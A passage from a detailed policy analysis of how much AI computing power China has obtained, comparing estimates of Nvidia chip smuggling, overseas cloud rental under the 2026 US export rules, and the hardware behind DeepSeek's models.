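Epoch AI puts the upper bound for this rate at 80 percent in its main text but at 60 percent in a note on its methods. The medians are nearly the same (25 and 24.5 percent), so the central estimate hardly depends on which upper bound is right. But using 60 percent raises the smallest total in the last column from 190,000 to 255,000 H100e.

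To estimate the share of chip smuggling that authorities detect, Epoch AI used studies of tax evasion, where they detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent, rather than evidence about chips. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deliveries. That is reasonable, but there is also reason to expect a low rate. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

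Dividing by a detection rate also multiplies any error in the recorded cases. At a detection rate of 25 percent, each H100e that Epoch AI adds to the list raises the estimate by 3.2 H100e, after the 20 percent discount for inaccurate reports. If none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the total falls from 610,000 to about 435,000. If all of them did, it rises to about 790,000. Settling the facts of this one case could shift the estimate by more than the recorded total for all the other cases, before the discount and the division.

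Using a single detection rate for every case is also a simplification, because large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones. If investigators find half of the compute in schemes the size of Supermicro's and a quarter of the rest, the total would be about 350,000 H100e, more than 40 percent below the estimate based on a uniform 25 percent rate. These rates are only an illustration, but they are no less plausible than the uniform one.

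Counting the 240,000 chips in the newer allegation would probably increase Epoch AI's diversion estimate, but by much less than a simple calculation implies. Adding them to the list and dividing by the assumed 25 percent detection rate would more than double the estimate. But if the allegation is true, investigators have found a much larger share of the smuggling than Epoch AI assumed, so the detection rate should rise too.

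### Counting the sellers

The resale estimate uses a model that Grunewald and Fist built for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its main calculation is short:

Chips smuggled per year = number of vendors × average chips sold per vendor

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches and assumed the true figure could be half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. For sales, they used 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

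The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor a year, which multiply to about 118,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

The volume range is more doubtful than the vendor count. In Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that average, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips. They extended the range above 200 because journalists had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes one of these deals, in which an electrical appliance company ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million. A few such deals can exceed the yearly sales of dozens of small vendors, so the total depends mostly on large sellers,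 about whom there is little information.

Online listings provide a rough check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese platforms. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips. But only some sellers on one platform gave a quantity, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been offering the same chips. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

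Their model includes a second kind of smuggling, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 20 percent chance that this happened in 2024 in addition to sales by small vendors. The Megaspeed allegation describes roughly this kind of operation, so if it is true, the 20 percent may have been too low, at least for 2025.

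The overall median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. In October 2023, the same two researchers had put the 2024 median at 12,500, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. They raised it elevenfold after journalists reported much larger deals. They warn that they modeled ways smuggling could succeed rather than ways it could fail, which probably makes the estimate too high.

When Epoch AI updated the model for 2025, it widened the range for the number of vendors to 20 to 200, because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also allowed for vendors selling up to 40,000 chips a year while the H20 was restricted. It assumed that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers journalists could find, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest. It estimated that 700,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

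Prices give some idea of how scarce the chips were. The appliance company's order works out at $50,000 per chip, including the server, twice the $25,000 that Epoch AI's Singapore figures imply. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips generally sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Grunewald and Fist, looking mainly at 2024, found that smuggled chips did not sell for much more than American prices and that delivery took weeks rather than months. At 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a buyer would get half to two-thirds as much compute as an American buyer with the same budget.

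### How averaging the two estimates narrows the range

Epoch AI averages random draws from the diversion and resale simulations, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000 H100e, is closer to the resale median than expected from this weighting, because occasional very large draws from either distribution pull up the average.

Averaging also makes the range narrower than that of either estimate. This is justified if the errors in the two are unrelated, because an overestimate in one will often offset an underestimate in the other. But the estimates share some evidence, since five cases, including the three large deals, appear on both the diversion list and the resale list. If the errors are correlated, the combined range should be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

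The lower end of the range matters most to anyone arguing that enforcement worked reasonably well. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. But if its diversion estimate has the usual lognormal distribution, that estimate alone gives roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower. The near certainty therefore relies heavily on the vendor model, which is less well documented than the diversion estimate.

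### Three estimates with shared inputs

The table compares the three main public estimates. Ranges are 90 percent ranges.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 140,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
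| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and based its 2025 simulation on the same approach. Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024, and the two later estimates also share the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times's reporting from 2025. If the CNAS assumption about sales per vendor is too high, all three estimates are too high.

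Part of the difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates comes from how they convert chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are worth only 0.32 H100e each. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Each B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as roughly 2.5 H100e.

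The estimates are also sensitive to individual news stories. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro indictment, although the indictment did not change the number of chips that had been smuggled.

How much smuggling a stricter rule would have prevented depends on when it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 of the 660,000 smuggled H100e, less than a quarter, had arrived by the end of 2024. Perfect enforcement up to that date would have removed only that amount, and a rule that took effect a year later could have prevented almost none of the 660,000. Epoch AI also splits 2024 by quarter, with 18 percent of the year's total in the first and 33 percent in the last, but it derives these shares from H100 production, not from dated deliveries.

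None of these figures accounts for chips that sit idle or break. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and says it is an open question how well other engineers can repair them. Conversely, Epoch AI's regular statistics on who owns the world's AI chips exclude smuggled chips from the Chinese total, so using them to compare China with American companies understates what China has.

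### The surge after the H20 restriction

In the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. One reseller handled almost $400 million of this. The B200 was the most sought-after model. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents, assuming 55 percent were B200s.

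At that rate, a full year's smuggling would be 176,000 H100e, little more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The rest of the estimate represents sales that journalists did not see. The $1 billion cannot be added to the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment, because the two figures may include many of the same chips. Those servers reached China in the same months, and the Financial Times repeatedly found Supermicro products on sale.

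The restriction probably increased demand for smuggled chips, but B200s were also becoming available in quantity that spring, and Chinese buyers would have had reason to want them even with the H20 on sale. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington reopened H20 sales that summer. China then discouraged H20 imports, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence of whether smuggling picked up again. The sales total alone therefore does not show how much of the surge replaced H20s, which must be known to estimate the substitution rate.

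### Purchase and shipping records

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government documents and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. In September 2026 it reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found that 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong trading company accounted for $8.7 million in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

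These amounts come to $15 million, which is tiny beside the modeled totals and less than 1 percent of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS is almost certain that they understate the true volume, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips named explicitly in them. Such records can show that restricted chips are sold in China, and sometimes who buys them, but they put no useful limit on the total.

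A purchase also does not prove smuggling. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) include four A100s that a state research institute bought and a tender, not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Nvidia sold both models legally in China until export rules covered them, so chips that changed hands in 2025 may have entered the country lawfully years earlier. By contrast, Nvidia launched the H100 after the October 2022 rule, so almost any H100 in China implies a breach.

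C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This finding is relevant to the investigation in Singapore, but it is not evidence of where the missing chips went.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs data provide the only estimate that does not depend on vendor counts or detection rates. A shipment between two countries should appear in the trade statistics of both, as an export in one and an import in the other. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared the two sets of records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

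Epoch AI describes the $3.2 billion difference as consistent with smuggling. That sum would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices and with the chips in the Supermicro case, or 128,000 if the servers contained only H100s at $25,000 each. The higher figure is just over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate and the lower one is a fifth, and both cover only a single transit country.

Lawful trade can also produce such a gap. Exporting countries often record a shipment's next stop, while importing countries record where the goods were made. China could therefore record a server built in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes the same effect in US-China trade, where American import figures exceeded China's reported exports because goods passed through Hong Kong. Malaysia's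 export statistics may also omit goods that only pass through a free-trade zone. Import values usually include freight and insurance too, but these add too little to the price of an expensive server to explain a sixfold difference.

The servers may not have contained restricted chips either. World Trade Atlas, which maps trade in computing equipment, warns that the standard product codes do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors and computers. Some of the $3.8 billion could be ordinary servers, or servers with H20s shipped before those chips were restricted in April 2025.

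Comparing the same records from before October 2022 would help to separate these explanations. Shipments already passed through Hong Kong and free-trade zones then, so a proportionally similar gap in those years would suggest that routing is the cause. A gap that appeared only after the controls would be much stronger evidence of smuggling. For now, the customs gap makes it plausible that 100,000 H100e or more were smuggled through Malaysia, but it does not establish a minimum.

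Malaysia's imports are even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, but others stayed in Malaysian data centers and so were not smuggled.

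## Contracts and site reports: computing rented outside China

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad lawfully even when they could not import them. Export rules apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or hands over. A cloud company in Malaysia that rents out an Nvidia server keeps the server, and its customer in Shanghai receives only the results of the calculations. BIS had earlier advised that such services fell outside its regulations because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user," as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to renting, which suggests its officials doubted whether existing law went that far. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

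Rented computing is the least certain of the four routes because the companies that know the figures don't publish them. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the requirement never took effect. Lawful renting also leaves no court record, since prosecutors have no reason to investigate it. Estimates therefore rely on press reports, tender documents and the occasional announced contract.

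### Two estimates from similar evidence

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of computing rented outside China has a median of 1.026 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It starts with clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad, then adds ranges for capacity they rent in American, European and other Asian data centers. It applies a multiplier for unreported renting and combines the inputs in a Monte Carlo simulation. At the median, renting is the largest of the four routes, ahead of Chinese production at 904,000 H100e, but the two ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be the reverse.

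*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a far wider range, from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from reported rentals. The upper figure is all the AI chips sold minus those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| What King counts | H100e remaining |
| --- | --- |
| AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
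| After removing capacity that cloud companies set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups together | 9 million |

The 9 million is therefore everything available to rent commercially anywhere in the world. It is a very loose upper limit on what Chinese companies use, because they could be using all of it only if every bank, hospital, university and startup that rents AI chips were Chinese. King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

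A total drawn from press reports is a lower bound only if the reported chips exist, are running and serve Chinese customers. Reports about data centers often give planned capacity, and some of the computing King describes in Malaysia is still to come.

ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower figure. If the 670,000 H100e are real, the median implies that reporters have found about 65 percent of the renting, and the top of ChinaTalk's range implies 37 percent. Both are higher than the 25 percent that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling. A higher share seems reasonable because companies have less reason to hide something legal, but nobody has measured it. The two estimates are close, but this only weakly confirms them because both rely on public reports of the same few large projects.

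A second estimate, by ChinaTalk, starts from how much computing China would need to train and serve its models. It also arrives at a total of about 2.8 million H100e for all routes. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e inside China leaves about 1 million rented abroad. If the estimate of need were off by 20 percent, the rented amount could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.5 million. ChinaTalk describes the method as less precise than counting chips, so it can't narrow the range much.

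How much renting matters also depends on how much computing is already inside China. King writes that ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing would raise China's total by at least 80 percent, which implies a stock inside China of at most about 1.25 million H100e. ChinaTalk itself counts 1.8 million, which would make the increase 56 percent.

### The clusters on record

Few reports give a firm number of chips. In the best-documented case, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian company operates them in 32 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. At 72 chips per rack, that is 2,304 chips, or roughly 5,800 H100e.

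The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to a much larger deal in December 2025, worth $1.2 billion, for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) from a Japanese cloud provider. Together the two contracts account for only 4 percent of ChinaTalk's median, and most of the rest comes from clusters whose size is uncertain.

Judging by the Tencent contract, renting costs roughly $80,000 per B200, or about $32,000 per H100e. The appliance company that bought smuggled H100s in 2024 paid $50,000 each, including the servers, and still had to find a building and electricity. The comparison is imperfect because a renter must eventually return the chips. Even so, a large company with access to foreign data centers had little financial reason to smuggle.

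ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most important customer in these estimates. Its cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's simulation. ByteDance also uses B200s through a Malaysian cloud provider, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. ChinaTalk identifies the provider as Aolani Cloud. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia, but ChinaTalk could assign only ranges to them.

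ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed also rents computing to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. If the GPUs that Nvidia did find at Megaspeed's sites were the same mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the missing 50,000, they would be about 190,000 H100e. How many of them serve Chinese customers is unknown. If the missing chips were in another foreign data center with Chinese customers, they would move from the smuggling estimate to the renting estimate, and the total would hardly change. Adding the two estimates without checking for such cases risks counting the same chips twice.

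The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Seeking access is weaker evidence than a contract, and these cases don't add to the count of chips.

### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. If that were right, a million rented H100e would let them serve models but do little to help them build better ones.

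Delays between the chips in a cluster slow training, but the developer's own distance from the cluster matters much less, because the developer only has to send the training data once, monitor the run and collect the finished model. A training set of 15 trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, would take up about 60 terabytes and fit on a few large hard drives.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law, but also that Malaysian law did not control servers with AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language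 models in Southeast Asian data centers, which is more direct evidence against the latency argument.

Latency makes it hard to combine distant sites into one cluster. A company with 10,000 chips in Johor and 10,000 in Japan can't simply run them as 20,000. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* explains that newer methods of distributed training could make this possible by reducing how often the sites must exchange results. Until those methods work well at scale, the largest single site matters more for training than the total in ChinaTalk's estimate.

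Chinese law probably limits the use of chips rented abroad more than distance does. A reader who disputed ChinaTalk's latency claim pointed to China's restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad. A developer can train on public text in Malaysia, but any training on customers' conversations may have to happen in China. The same restrictions make it harder to serve Chinese users from abroad. So the rented chips are best suited to early training on public data, experiments, and serving customers outside China.

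Renters also risk losing access. Carnegie Endowment finds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years, longer than US chip rules have usually gone unchanged. A foreign provider can end a rental in a day, whereas a company can keep using a smuggled H100 or an Ascend chip whatever the US government decides. So controls on renting, unlike controls on sales, can take away computing that Chinese developers already use.

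### The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries

Instead of renting chips abroad, a Chinese company could have a foreign subsidiary buy them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, confirms that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. A supplier would need a license to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, just as it would to supply Alibaba in Hangzhou.

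This requirement dates from November 17, 2023, but companies had reason to wonder whether it still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. A year later, BIS said the older requirement had remained in effect.

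The guidance allowed legitimate data center operators to keep using and servicing their installed chips until further notice, so it did not reduce existing capacity. It also did not address Malaysian or American companies that bought chips and rented them to Chinese ones. Existing rules may or may not have covered some of the clusters that ChinaTalk counts as "built by Chinese entities abroad", depending on who owns the chips. If a Chinese subsidiary bought them without a license after November 2023, better enforcement could have stopped the sale, but if Oracle owned them, stopping the arrangement required a new rule, at least on the reading that nearly everyone used until November 2026.

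### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS released that rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

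An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would also exceed the limit. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 45 times the limit.

The limit applies to the total computing that a data center provides to covered companies, rather than to each customer separately. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each from one site would together exceed it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule instead allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP per year.

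Operators must also count "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but connecting the sites for one large training run would risk subjecting them to the combined limit. Keeping all of ChinaTalk's million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 separate data centers.

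Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- A license is also necessary if an operator uses the computing to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- Chips already delivered for another purpose come under the rule if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit.
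- Suppliers must ask how a data center checks its customers' ownership. If the operator refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt.

The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Oracle could therefore receive chips in Johor without this second license, but it would still be subject to the limit on renting to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license, with an exception for preapproved companies.

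Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for a company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but weaker for an operator content to keep renting out the chips it already has.

One exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that operators must report their use of the exemption to BIS, and that it excludes systems containing generative models. ByteDance has an obvious use for the exemption because recommendations are central to TikTok. The same GPUs can run a recommender or train a language model, so BIS will depend heavily on what operators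 report.

The rule's largest gap is in the United States. It doesn't cover chips in American data centers because they haven't left the country, so Chinese companies can still rent them. How much of the lost foreign computing they could replace this way depends on whether American providers have spare capacity and want the business. Switching is unusually easy because the customer needs only a new contract.

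Under the rule, BIS will consider applications case by case and may approve some of the existing contracts. WilmerHale questions whether the law gives BIS authority over a foreign company's rental service. BIS also retroactively reads its 2023 rule as covering data centers whose main user was a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster calls that reading contestable, but if it survived a challenge, operators could face penalties for contracts they had believed were legal.

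### After the Trump and Xi meeting

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect, and neither side announced a change to it. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough and predicts more tension before the two countries' trade truce expires in January.

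The next day Trump told reporters that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept no chips going there at all. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. A literal ban would limit the supply of rentable computing in places such as Johor far more than the November rule does, but he announced no measure to enact it.

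BIS did act against individual companies. Effective November 23, it added seven firms from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, a register of buyers that need special licenses. The notice is among the later documents listed with PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

How strictly BIS will apply the November rule is hard to predict because the administration is divided over it. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. But BIS decides the license applications and answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favored selling American chips to China. The decisions on existing contracts, due by mid-February, will be the first real evidence of how much rented computing the rule removes.

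## Developers' own papers and statements: what individual laboratories had

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e covers all of China, and each developer could use only a small part of it. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a 2026 investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put his company's computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. That would be 0.7 percent of the national total. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. An estimate for a single developer needs figures of this kind, which come from technical papers, stock-market filings and executives' remarks.

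### From a national total to one laboratory

China's AI chips are spread among many owners. At the same meeting, according to a partial translation in The Low Down, Liang complained that the United States had perhaps three companies building general-purpose models while China had far too many, which spread China's resources thin. Other chips never reach a model developer. ChinaTalk assigns 45,000 H100e to government surveillance, military and industrial systems, though it has less confidence in that number than in any other part of its estimate. AI compute is also spread among many users worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half.

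Serving users takes up much of a laboratory's computing capacity. Cunningham (*The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, 2026) estimates that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips running mostly DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In the second week of November 2026, users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent 59.2 trillion tokens through the newer V4.1 Flash, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. That is 8.5 trillion a day, or half to three-quarters of what those 16,000 chips could handle. Some of this traffic probably went to other companies' servers, but DeepSeek also has to serve its own app's users.

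### DeepSeek's H800 cluster

DeepSeek is the best-documented Chinese developer because it described the hardware it used to train V3, its model of December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours and was finished in under two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost $5.576 million.

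This sum covers only the final run, and DeepSeek said that it excluded earlier research and trial runs. It presumably also excludes the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate. A company that owns its chips also has to pay for them up front. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the cluster would have cost $51 million.

Some people doubted the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, but the figure is believable without any hidden chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed no better. Most of the gap comes from the difference in design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. Llama uses all 405 billion, also eleven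 times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

The design also suits the H800's slower links. DeepSeek arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and wrote its own code for traffic between servers. It avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer of a model across several chips and makes them exchange results constantly. It also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much space as the usual 16-bit ones. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this work, so the design supports DeepSeek's account of its hardware. It doesn't prove that account, because the same methods save time on H100s too.

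Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, cited company records that attributed R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. DeepSeek had used almost the same phrase in its V3 paper, so the wording is weak evidence of anything new. The technical support matters more for a counterfactual, because without the H800 DeepSeek would also have had to fit its software to a different chip, perhaps with less help.

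DeepSeek's V3 cluster of 2,048 H800s was only part of its fleet. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021. If these were A100s, the best Nvidia chip on sale at the time, they amounted to about 3,200 H100e, more than the V3 cluster. Because High-Flyer acquired them before the first controls, no stricter version of the October 2022 rule would have removed them.

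### The reports of smuggled Blackwell chips

In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing six people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. Dealers had allegedly installed the servers in countries that could buy them legally, then taken them apart and sent the pieces to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the dealers dismantled the servers only after server companies had inspected the installations. Nvidia said, according to The Decoder, that it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centers. Its response addresses the alleged smuggling method but not whether DeepSeek had the chips.

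A US official went further in February 2026, saying anonymously that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew, so the statement may rest on separate intelligence or partly on the same sources as the December article. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model. This makes the claim hard to disprove, since a lack of such signs would also be consistent with it.

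The quantity is plausible. Four thousand B200s would have about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s, which is only 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 but roughly five times the computing power of the V3 cluster. Since the evidence is anonymous testimony without documents, an estimate of how better enforcement would have affected DeepSeek should include one version with these chips and one without.

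### The hardware behind V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascends. Cunningham points out that "training" could mean several things here. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, resembles serving users, which Ascends do fairly well, while Nvidia's advantage is largest in pre-training.

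Liang reportedly told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving models but puts Nvidia's advantage in large training runs at eight or ten to one. He concludes that the 16,000 chips could plausibly have served DeepSeek's users as of July and done much of the later training, but that there is no evidence DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

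The dates also limit which chips DeepSeek could have used. According to the minutes, most of the 20,000 H-series equivalents had arrived in the two months before the meeting. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to May 20, which puts those arrivals in late March or later. The US official had described V4 as already trained in February. If all of this is accurate, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 with fewer than 10,000 H100e of its own, plus anything it rented. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes Huawei's allocation, which would make up half of it at 2.5 H100e per B-series chip.

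DeepSeek intends to rely more on Chinese chips for later models. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) reports that Liang called this one of the company's biggest strategic bets and expected Huawei's deliveries between late 2026 and early 2027. It also cites a mainland media calculation that a model with two trillion parameters requires 30,000 H100s. Checking that number requires knowing how long the run would last, because half as many chips could do the same work in twice the time.

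### Estimating compute from a published model

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate the compute for pre-training:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPU-hours = training compute ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

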